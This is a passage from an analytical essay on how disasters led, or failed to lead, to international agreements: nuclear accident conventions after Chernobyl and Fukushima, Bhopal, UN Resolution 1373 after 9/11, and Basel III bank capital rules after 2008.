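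In the final hours the delegates settled on an article saying that states "may notify" others of accidents that the treaty does not otherwise cover. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) then declared that they would report such accidents voluntarily. The binding duty covers military reactors, including those on ships and submarines, and Australia's expert thought it unprecedented for a multilateral treaty to cover civil and military facilities together. France's expert, however, said that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security, which would make the duty weakest for the reactors that governments most want to keep secret.

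The assistance convention left out any general rule on who should pay for the harm an accident does abroad. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but was next to a large French plant, objected that a country could cause an accident, help its victims and then charge them for the help. Its expert said his government was unlikely to sign. A list published by Watanabe shows that by August 1987 Luxembourg had signed the notification convention but not the assistance convention.

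### The safety rules that did not follow

Both treaties deal with what governments do after an accident, so neither would have made the Chernobyl reactor safer. Austria, Finland and West Germany also wanted mandatory safety standards, with international inspections to check compliance. In November 1986 more than 170 experts from 48 countries met in Vienna to consider the idea and concluded that mandatory international rules were unnecessary.

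By 1986 the IAEA had some 60 codes and guides on the siting, design and operation of nuclear plants, but few governments had committed to following them. In a survey reported by GAO, only nine countries said they had officially endorsed them or used them as legal requirements, and three of the nine had no operating nuclear power plant.

The United States was among the countries that resisted binding standards and inspections. American officials argued that governments would negotiate the standards down to the lowest common denominator, and that inspections would infringe on national sovereignty. The State Department also expected safety inspections of the world's 396 power reactors to cost more than the $38 million a year the IAEA was already spending to check that countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The head of the IAEA thought some of the standards could still become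 binding minimum rules.

Governments had also objected to the assistance treaty on grounds of sovereignty, but the accident overcame that objection. A duty to report accidents restricts a government only rarely, whereas mandatory inspection would have affected every reactor all the time and might have required expensive changes. A ready text saves time once governments are willing to agree, but it does little to make them willing. The split between notification and inspection resembles the partial test ban of 1963, except that Washington had demanded inspectors in the test ban talks and was now among the governments opposing them.

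The IAEA instead expanded a voluntary programme of visits to nuclear plants. At a government's invitation, a team of ten to fifteen experienced specialists, many of them managers from foreign nuclear plants, spent about three weeks at a plant and then gave the government a confidential report. The IAEA increased the budget for these visits, with nine planned for 1987 and seventeen for 1988. It did not systematically check whether plants followed the advice.

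Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, eight years after the accident. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments were worried about the reactors it had built across eastern Europe, so Chernobyl was only part of the reason. The convention requires states to maintain laws and regulators for civil nuclear power plants on land, and to meet general requirements in areas such as design, staffing and emergency planning. It relies on peer review instead of inspections. Every three years each state submits a report on its own performance, and the other parties question it at a meeting.

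In the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, IAEA lawyers judge this procedure a success. They report that the second review meeting, in 2002, attracted about three times as many delegates as the first, and that by 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. The participants in the 2005 meeting also concluded that they were all complying with the convention. Because they were judging themselves, this is better evidence of their willingness to take part than of the safety of their reactors.

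### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. No government reported an accident. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone in Europe, but their spread over such a wide area implied a large release. A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, so scientists suspected a plant that reprocesses used fuel or manufactures radioactive sources.

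France's radiation protection institute compared the measurements with the winds and placed the likely source between the Volga and the Urals. In November, Russia's own weather service published data from Argayash, in the southern Urals, where contamination in late September was nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. Argayash is about 30 kilometres from Mayak, a large complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel.

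In 2019 Olivier Masson, of the French institute, and dozens of colleagues published more than a thousand measurements from across Europe and beyond. They concluded that the release had probably happened in the southern Urals, during an advanced stage of reprocessing. They suggested that it was connected with work on a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

Russia denied responsibility. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said there had been no accident at its plants, and a Russian commission suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA knew of no re-entry that would explain the cloud. There is strong evidence that the cloud came from the southern Urals, where Mayak is the obvious candidate. But the case against Mayak is circumstantial, because outsiders have not been able to establish what happened inside the plant.

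Even a proven release from Mayak would not settle whether Russia broke the notification convention. The treaty covers reprocessing plants, and the ruthenium crossed borders, but Russia could argue that such small amounts had no radiological safety significance for any other country. The French institute estimated that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986 might have covered an accident of that size, but only if Russia had taken such measures, and it announced none. No government took the matter to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice.

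Monitoring had improved greatly since 1986, and governments voluntarily sent the IAEA their measurements, much as the abandoned article would have required. They could estimate roughly where and when the release had occurred, but the convention gave them no way to make Russia explain it.

The notification convention had 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. It is hard to establish how often any party has formally invoked the convention, because governments send reports through an IAEA system that is closed to the public and also use that system for events to which the treaty does not strictly apply. The clearest case is probably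 Fukushima in 2011, when Japan began reporting to the IAEA within hours.

The assistance convention has a more definite record. Brazil asked for help under it in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its radioactive contents. Japan apparently did not use it after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and IAEA experts criticised Japan for this, according to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, a report by the news agency AFP. Brazil's government wanted help, and the whole world could see that something was wrong at Fukushima. There is no well-known case in which the notification convention led a government to reveal a serious accident it could otherwise have hidden.

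## Three large accidents that led to no new treaty

Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 also alarmed people around the world, but no new treaty followed soon afterwards. Bhopal killed far more people in a few days than Chernobyl did, so the number of deaths does not explain the difference.

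### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in a reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room showed that it had closed. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping as steam, and part of the core melted. The radioactive release added about 1 millisievert to the dose at the edge of the site, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. But for several days nobody could rule out a hydrogen explosion, and about 140,000 people left the area.

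An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that no treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident because nothing harmful crossed a border and the United States could fix the failures by itself. This is mostly right. A presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator, was unfit, as then organised, to ensure acceptable safety. The NRC ordered a long list of changes to equipment and procedures, and made power companies write and rehearse emergency plans. France made similar improvements without needing anyone's agreement.

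One of the gaps was international, however. The same kind of valve had stuck open, with similarly misleading readings, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Beznau plant in Switzerland, but both crews had recognised the problem in time. The NRC had a report on Davis-Besse but did not pass its lesson on to Three Mile Island, and it learned about Beznau only after the Three Mile Island accident. Stephen Burns, then an NRC commissioner, describes this in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018).

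Governments filled this gap without a treaty. The NEA had started work in 1978 on a shared system for reporting incidents. Its members approved the system in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to other countries in 1983. In 1982 the IAEA also began the voluntary plant visits that it expanded after Chernobyl. Discussions after Three Mile Island led to the guidelines that later served as a ready text for the 1986 conventions.

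The American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sets standards, inspects its members' plants and lets the companies compare their results. The companies had a strong reason to accept this, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The NRC could also shut down a plant whose managers ignored INPO's advice. INPO and the NRC still work closely, and the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists INPO as co-author.

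After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, modeling it on INPO. It brought Soviet and Western operators into one system of mutual inspection, which governments had been unwilling to make compulsory. But no world regulator backs WANO as the NRC backs INPO. When operators checked their plants after Fukushima, each country followed its own rules. "Everyone used different criteria," WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, said in the World Energy Council's *Prospects low for international nuclear safety standards*.

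### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. Several safety systems were out of service or too small to cope. The gas drifted over crowded neighbourhoods while people slept.

Nobody knows how many died. Officials first counted about 2,300 deaths, and the authorities later accepted more than 5,000 death claims. Amnesty International estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days and more than 22,000 in all. The figures vary partly because families and volunteers buried or cremated many bodies before anyone recorded them, and partly because it is hard to tell which later deaths the gas caused. The state government counted more than 550,000 injured.

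All of these people were in India, and the argument that followed was mainly about who should pay them. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while the Indian government and most independent investigators blamed poor design and maintenance. India sued in New York, but in 1986 an American judge sent the case back to the Indian courts. India had sought more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. An Indian court convicted seven former managers of the Indian company in 2010. India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement in 2023.

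The Indian government could sue for compensation without other governments' consent, but a treaty on the duties of multinational companies would have needed the consent of the countries where those companies were based. The United Nations had been negotiating a code of conduct for such companies since 1977, but countries could not agree on chemical plant safety separately from the rest of the code. The code also covered nationalisation and the treatment of foreign investors, on which rich and poor countries disagreed, and the talks ended in 1992 without an agreement.

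National laws changed sooner. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986 and tightened its factory law in 1987. The United States passed a law in 1986 that made companies tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held. Congress had another reason to act, because a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985.

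Binding international rules came through the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for working conditions. It adopted a convention on chemicals at work in 1990 and one on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, nearly nine years after Bhopal. The 1993 convention requires employers to identify major hazards and plan for accidents. A country that bans a process as too dangerous must also make the ban known to countries that import the technology. The convention does not settle when a parent company must pay for an accident at a foreign subsidiary, which was the main dispute after Bhopal. Only about twenty countries have ratified it. India did so in 2008, and the United States has not.

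A much less deadly accident did contribute to a treaty. In November 1986 a warehouse fire near Basel, Switzerland, washed pesticides into the Rhine. The fire killed no people, but the pesticides flowed through several countries and killed fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream. By 1992 European governments had a convention on industrial accidents whose effects cross borders. Bhopal and earlier accidents also influenced that convention. Still, governments agreed most readily on accidents that could harm neighbouring countries.

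### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded all but one of its back-up generators. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated 7, the highest level, on the international scale for nuclear events.

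Several governments proposed new binding rules. Russia wanted to amend the notification convention to require countries to report specified details of an accident within 24 hours and to publish their radiation measurements, but too few parties supported holding a conference on the idea. Russia and Switzerland also wanted to make IAEA standards and outside reviews compulsory under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 1994 treaty that relies on peer review. According to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011 all 151 IAEA members instead endorsed a voluntary action plan.

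Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with a two-sentence amendment, reproduced in IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). States would have to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. These objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify improvements. At a meeting in 2014, two-thirds of the parties present voted to send the amendment to a diplomatic conference, and only Canada and the United States dissented.

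Most of the disagreement was over the sentence about existing plants. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least thirty years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Changing a reactor's design is far easier than changing a reactor already in operation. An American official compared the proposal to trying to "drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen", according to Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*.

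Safety upgrades cost far more in France than in the United States. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reported that France's main power company was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, including reinforced bunkers for back-up power. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100 reactors, mostly for portable generators and reserves of cooling water. That is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. (Other estimates put French spending at four or five times the American level.) American nuclear plants were already struggling to compete with cheap natural gas. Diplomats said Washington also feared that the amendment would make its own approach look less safe.

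Russia, which exported more reactors than any other country, sided with the United States, although relations between the two were at their worst since the Cold War because of Ukraine. Hibbs adds that reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments because each feared a rule that would suit a competitor's design. Accounts of China's and India's positions differ. In October 2014 diplomats told Bloomberg that both had given the European proposal some support because they were mainly building new reactors. The Swiss regulator later named them, along with the United States, as countries that had not consented.

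Opponents also argued that ratification would take years (The Japan Times, 2015). Three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of 77, would have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and a country that refused would not be bound. The concern was reasonable, since governments had amended the treaty on protecting nuclear material in 2005 and that amendment did not enter into force until 2016. But some of the governments that predicted a failure to ratify would have caused it themselves by not ratifying.

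Switzerland decided not to force a vote, and on 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Its principle for new plants is close to the Swiss text and in places more specific. For existing plants, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, which leaves each government to judge what is practicable.

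### Why Chernobyl and Fukushima had different results

The two accidents differed in several ways that affect whether governments want a treaty.

| | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealment | The Soviet government told nobody abroad for two days | Japan contacted the IAEA about an hour and a half after the earthquake |
| Harm to neighbours | Fallout over much of Europe | No significant release outside Japan |
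| Missing rule | No worldwide duty to report an accident | No single obvious gap |
| Cost of the proposed remedy | Small unless a country had an accident | Potentially billions of dollars for countries with old reactors |
| Rules already in place | Voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance | Binding conventions on reporting, assistance and reactor safety |

Japan was not completely open about the accident. In April 2011 the plant's owner pumped slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it. The company admitted in 2016 that it had avoided using the word "meltdown" in the early weeks. But the world knew about the accident from the first day, so no one could say that a stricter duty to report would have made much difference.

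The cost of the remedy probably mattered most. The Swiss amendment was more like the binding safety standards that governments rejected after Chernobyl than the accident-reporting duty they accepted.

The European Union did adopt binding rules. In July 2014 it revised its nuclear safety directive to include objectives much like the Swiss ones. Many of its members already required expensive upgrades, so the new rules added less expense for them, and EU governments can pass such a law by majority vote. After Fukushima, Japan also joined a 1997 convention on compensation for nuclear damage, which then entered into force in April 2015.

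### Whether Fukushima needed a treaty

Burns argues in the NEA article that the absence of treaty changes after Fukushima was not a failure. He thinks governments did better to focus on technical criteria, public protection and improved guidance, which they could change without waiting for ratification. A good deal of evidence supports this view. By 2015, nearly every country that had nuclear plants and belonged to the safety convention had reassessed its plants or promised to. The NRC required better equipment for severe accidents and new studies of earthquake and flood risks. The IAEA gained a larger role in emergencies, including forecasting how an accident might develop, according to IAEA (2022).

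Japan was also already bound by the safety convention before the accident, and the convention covered the siting of plants and the independence of regulators. In 2010 Japan reported that it was complying, but Hibbs concludes that it apparently was not. If so, another rule on paper would not have helped much.

The convention's 2008 meeting also gives reason to doubt the system of peer review. Other countries criticised Japan there for being slow to reform a reporting system in which falsified inspection data had been found, and they urged it to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes. They had noticed weaknesses three years before the accident but had no power to make Japan correct them. Compulsory outside inspections might have helped, depending on what inspectors could require, but governments had rejected them before the dispute over old reactors began.

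The results of the Vienna Declaration are mixed as well. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, called it a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. By 2018 his agency described the first results as "sobering", because Japan was the only country outside Europe to have adopted concrete duties to upgrade old plants. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (April 2026) recorded that national reports, in which countries assess themselves as Japan did in 2010, "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration. Thirteen of the 98 parties had submitted no report, though none of them operates a nuclear power plant.

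## The attacks of 11 September 2001 and rapid counter-terrorism law

A decision of the United Nations Security Council can bind countries that never ratify it, unlike the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety. On the night of 28 September 2001, the Council imposed new legal duties on every UN member in a three-minute meeting.

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, was living in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, who ruled most of the country.

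The Council responded with Resolution 1373, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). It requires all states to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and to freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit or assist such acts. States must also deny terrorists a safe haven, control their own borders and help with one another's investigations. The Council gave governments 90 days to tell a new Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all Council members, what they had done.

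### Law without ratification

A resolution passes the fifteen-member UN Security Council with nine votes, provided that none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) votes against it. Every country that joins the UN agrees in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, so no parliament has to ratify them. Rostow (2002), in *Before and After*, explains that the Council marks the binding parts of a resolution with the word "decides". Resolution 1373 uses "decides" for its rules on money and safe havens, and the weaker "calls upon" for its requests to share more operational intelligence and to join the existing treaties on terrorism.

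The Council had used its binding powers often in the 1990s, but always to deal with a particular conflict (Marschik 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislator?*). It imposed sanctions on Libya, for example, after the bombing of an American airliner over Scotland. Resolution 1373, by contrast, applied to all countries and had no end date. Costa Rica's representative said that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history (quoted in Talmon 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislature*).

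### A treaty that few had joined

The Council could act quickly partly because, like the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions, it had an existing text to work from. The UN General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, and the resolution's clause on collecting money follows that convention almost word for word. The Council also had a model for the new committee in a similar one it had set up in 1999 to run sanctions against the Taliban.

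The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* opened for signature in January 2000 and needed 22 parties to enter into force. The official treaty record shows that by 11 September 2001, 43 countries had signed it but only four had become parties: Botswana, Sri Lanka, Britain and Uzbekistan.

| Date | Parties to the convention |
| --- | --- |
| 11 September 2001 | 4 |
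| End of 2001 | 16 |
| End of 2002 | 64 |
| End of 2003 | 107 |
| End of 2004 | 132 |
| End of 2005 | 149 |

Another 89 countries signed the convention between the attacks and the end of 2001, 48 of them in one week in November, when leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It entered into force on 10 April 2002, seven months after the attacks. The Nuclear Energy Agency now lists 191 parties. Iran joined in October 2025, according to Verdragenbank.

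The convention would probably have entered into force even without the attacks. A similar convention on terrorist bombings, adopted in December 1997, took about three and a half years to do so, and the financing convention took a little over two. The jump from 4 parties to 107 in little more than two years is harder to explain without the attacks. But the figures don't show how much of the jump was due to the attacks and how much to the resolution, which had already imposed many of the convention's duties and so left governments with less reason to stay out. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also pressed countries in October 2001 to ratify the convention.

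When the Council voted, Britain was the only permanent member that had ratified the convention, so the other four imposed the core of the treaty on other countries before ratifying it themselves. The United States ratified it in June 2002 and China in 2006.

### Why hardly anyone objected

Resolution 1373 mainly restricted al-Qaeda and similar groups, whereas nuclear safety inspections would have restricted the governments that had to agree to them. These groups had no vote at the UN and no government willing to defend them there. Only three countries had ever recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. Freezing terrorists' money also did not put a state at a disadvantage against its rivals, so the fear of cheating that obstructs arms control hardly arose.

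The resolution also gave governments an international reason to monitor bank accounts, tighten borders and pass harsher criminal laws, which many interior ministries already wanted to do. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya and China was suppressing Uyghur separatists in Xinjiang, and both governments called their opponents terrorists.

Rosand, Millar and Fink (2022) write in *Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11* that smoke from the World Trade Center was still visible from UN headquarters. Governments wanted to show solidarity with the United States and knew that Washington was dividing the world into friends and enemies. Rosand and colleagues think it inconceivable that any state would have proposed adding controversial language on human rights in that mood.

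The Council also left terrorism undefined in Resolution 1373, avoiding the one question that was certain to divide its members. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the new committee, said that "what looks, smells, and kills like terrorism is terrorism".

Negotiations in the General Assembly that same autumn show how much this omission mattered. Governments were working on a comprehensive convention against terrorism, which did need a definition. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan pressed them to finish while the attacks were fresh, and according to Rostow they came close. But the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 states, wanted to exempt people fighting foreign occupation, with Israel and Kashmir in mind. It also wanted the definition to cover violations of the laws of war by national armies. Countries with large armies rejected this second demand,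 and the talks failed. Three of the organisation's members, Bangladesh, Mali and Tunisia, had voted for Resolution 1373 in the Security Council that September.

The alarm was the same in both places, so it cannot explain the different results. The Council needed only nine votes and no vetoes, and each member could keep its own view of who was a terrorist. Timing may have mattered too. Rostow, who was the chief lawyer at the US mission to the UN, doubts that the Council could have passed a similar resolution even a few weeks later.

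The Council did much less after militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, in September 2004. More than 330 people died, over half of them children. Russia wanted the Council to agree on a definition of terrorism and to extend its sanctions list beyond al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The Council came close to a definition, but its members could not agree on which other groups to list. Instead it set up a working group, which has rarely met.

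### What governments did with their new powers

Almost every UN member sent the Counter-Terrorism Committee a report within a year, which is a high rate of compliance for any international duty. The reports varied in quality. One country sent 58 single-spaced pages, while some states replied, in effect, that money laundering did not happen because it was illegal.

Rosand and colleagues credit the Council with making it harder for terrorists to travel and raise funds. As banks came under closer scrutiny, armed groups turned to kidnapping, oil sales and informal money transfers, which suggests the rules had some effect but the groups found ways around them. The Council expanded its counter-terrorism work for two decades without reviewing whether it reduced terrorism.

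Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) counted at least 51 countries that had counter-terrorism laws before the attacks, and more than 140 that passed or revised such laws in the eleven years after. Many of the new laws defined terrorism broadly. Resolution 1373's drafters had copied the convention's clause on money but left out its fairly narrow description of the acts that nobody may fund. Apart from crimes listed in earlier treaties, that description covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. Alvarez (2003), in *Hegemonic International Law Revisited*, notes that the convention also does more to protect the rights of the accused. The resolution mentions human rights only in connection with refugees.

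A government can use a broad definition of terrorism against people who are not terrorists. Human Rights Watch describes a case in Turkey in which two students held up a banner demanding free education at a protest in 2010. A court convicted them of belonging to an armed group, based on this and other peaceful protests, and sentenced them to eight years and five months in prison.

It is harder to say how much of this the Council caused. Turkey had a broad anti-terrorism law ten years before the attacks, and repressive governments can usually find another pretext. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, writing in The American Prospect (2011), makes the stronger claim that the United States used the Council to require other countries to pass their own versions of its Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers. She also argues that many governments then used the programme to restrict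 rights. Whatever its role in causing these restrictions, the Council did little to stop them. Greenstock said in 2002 that monitoring human rights was outside his committee's mandate. In 2003 the Council began to say that counter-terrorism measures must respect human rights, but Rosand and colleagues found no case in which it had publicly challenged a government's decision to call someone a terrorist.

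The speed that made the resolution possible also left it without an expiry date, so the law stayed in force after the alarm faded. A writer at Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, complains that the Council kept the resolution as its legal basis for far longer than any reasonable view of the crisis allowed. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*, Scheppele contrasts this body of law with the secret CIA prisons of the same period, which lasted only a few years.

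### Names on a list

The most successful resistance came from courts, and most of it concerned a separate set of sanctions that began in 1999. Resolution 1373 leaves each government to decide whose assets to freeze, but under these sanctions a committee of the Council draws up a list of names, and every country must freeze those people's assets and stop them from travelling. In January 2002 the Council extended the sanctions from Taliban-ruled Afghanistan to al-Qaeda's members and associates anywhere in the world.

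The United States proposed most of the first 200 or so names for the list after the attacks, with little evidence, and the other members of the committee rarely objected. People on the list did not learn the case against them and had no way to challenge it. Until December 2002 the rules did not provide for releasing money for food and medical care.

In September 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and of Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. The judges held that the EU could not carry out the UN Security Council's sanctions decisions without telling the people concerned what the evidence was and letting them reply. They did not rule on the decisions themselves. There was now a risk that European governments would stop enforcing the Council's sanctions list, so in 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson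 to examine requests for removal. Its sanctions committee took Kadi off the list in 2012, eleven years after adding him.

In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down the order that applied Resolution 1373 in Britain, because ministers had used it to freeze people's assets on suspicion without asking Parliament for the power. Parliament restored the power within weeks. The courts could make governments follow a fairer procedure, but only several years after the freezes began.

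### Plans that were waiting

After a shock, governments may adopt whichever plan is ready, whether or not it fits the cause. The financing rules only partly fitted the causes of the 11 September attacks. The official American commission on the attacks estimated that the plot cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, much of which the hijackers moved through ordinary banks without attracting attention. The commission was more troubled by weak airport security and by intelligence agencies' failure to share what they knew. Governments had a convention on terrorist financing ready because they had negotiated it after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998.

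The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 had a much weaker connection to the attacks. The same commission found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda to attack the United States. But removing Saddam Hussein from power had been official American policy since 1998, when several people who later joined President George W. Bush's administration publicly called for it. One of them, the deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz, argued for attacking Iraq when Bush met his advisers four days after the attacks, but Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first.

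Supporters of the Iraq war argued that, even if Iraq had no part in the attacks, the attacks had shown what terrorists were willing to do, and the United States could no longer risk a hostile government giving them chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That was a reason to reconsider many dangers, but it does not explain why Iraq came first. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons. An essay from UC Santa Barbara, *Might There Be an After, After 9/11?*, describes the war as a choice that the attacks did not make necessary.

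Public confusion about who was responsible for the attacks helped politicians use them to justify invading Iraq. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, take some encouragement from this episode. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that prepared politicians could use even a minor AI disaster in the same way. The fear that an AI disaster would bring the wrong response rests on the same precedent.

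The Security Council voted unanimously in November 2002 to send weapons inspectors back to Iraq, but France and Russia opposed a further resolution authorising war. Alvarez notes reports that the campaign for the Council's approval included economic threats against even its weakest members. The United States and Britain invaded without that approval. Al-Qaeda had no significant presence in the parts of Iraq that Saddam Hussein controlled, but a branch grew there during the occupation and later became Islamic State. In 2014, when thousands of foreigners were travelling to join that group, the Council ordered all states to make such journeys a crime. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 47 countries passed laws on these "foreign terrorist fighters", the largest wave of counter-terrorism legislation since the one that followed 11 September.

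## The 2008 financial crisis and international bank regulation

Making banks safer, unlike freezing terrorists' money, might put a country at a disadvantage, because banks compete across borders and safer ones may have to charge more for loans. Yet within two years of the collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, regulators from 27 countries and territories agreed to more than double the minimum cushion banks must have against losses. The agreement, known as Basel III, is not a treaty, and as of early December 2026 the United States had not adopted its last part.

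### Why no country wants to raise capital alone

A bank mostly lends money that it has borrowed from depositors and others. The rest belongs to its shareholders, who bought shares or left past profits in the bank, and is the core of what regulators call capital. Banks lend capital like the rest of their money, but when loans go bad, the shareholders lose first. A bank that has lent 100, of which 96 is borrowed, has capital of 4, so it can survive losing 3 but not 5.

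Regulators set minimum capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Under the first international rules, loans to companies counted at full value, most mortgages at half, and rich countries' government bonds at zero. A bank with 60 billion in company loans, 80 billion in such mortgages and 30 billion in such bonds had 170 billion in assets but only 100 billion in risk-weighted assets.

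Bankers tend to dislike capital because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Some economists reply that a safer bank can borrow more cheaply, which offsets much of the expense. But if a government acts alone in raising its minimum capital requirement, its banks may still lose business to less cautious foreign ones. It also gets only part of the benefit, because a bank failure at home does some of its damage abroad.

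Earlier shocks had pushed governments to work on this problem together. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt after it received German marks from other banks but before it paid them the dollars it owed in return. By the end of that year, the central bank governors of the leading Western economies had founded what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. According to Goodhart, a historian of the committee, they were most worried about turmoil in currency markets and the future of international lending.

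The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s then drew the committee's attention to bank capital. American and British regulators put pressure on the other members in January 1987 by announcing a joint standard that they might also apply to foreign banks in New York and London. In July 1988 the committee issued Basel I, which set minimum total capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The Bank for International Settlements, which houses the committee, writes in its *History of the Basel Committee* that members wanted to make banks more stable and to remove "a source of competitive inequality".

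### From Lehman to Basel III

The crisis was under way by August 2007, when banks became wary of lending to one another as losses on American mortgages spread. Regulators had been working on reforms for a year when Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Lehman's failure turned a serious problem into a panic. Lending between banks nearly stopped, and governments in America and Europe spent enormous sums rescuing banks.

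| Date | Step | Time since Lehman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2008 | First summit of G20 leaders, in Washington | 2 months |
| April 2009 | G20 leaders establish the Financial Stability Board | Under 7 months |
| September 2009 | G20 leaders call for new capital rules by the end of 2010 | 1 year |
| December 2009 | Basel Committee publishes its proposals | 15 months |
| September 2010 | Heads of central banks and regulators agree on the numbers | 2 years |
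| December 2010 | Basel Committee publishes Basel III | 27 months |
| January 2019 | Last date for banks to meet the main requirements in full | Over 10 years |

The G20, a group of large economies, had been a forum for finance ministers and central bankers since 1999. Its leaders first met because of the crisis, and their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) gave regulators a list of tasks, some due by the end of March 2009. It said little about how much capital banks should have. Regulators were to ensure that banks had enough "to sustain confidence" and to agree on a common definition of capital. The leaders also promised to avoid "over-regulation".

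The other institutions also existed before the crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, replaced the Financial Stability Forum. According to the FSB, the main industrial countries had set up the forum in 1999 on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, then head of Germany's central bank. The new board had more members and a broader mandate, but it could not compel a government to do anything.

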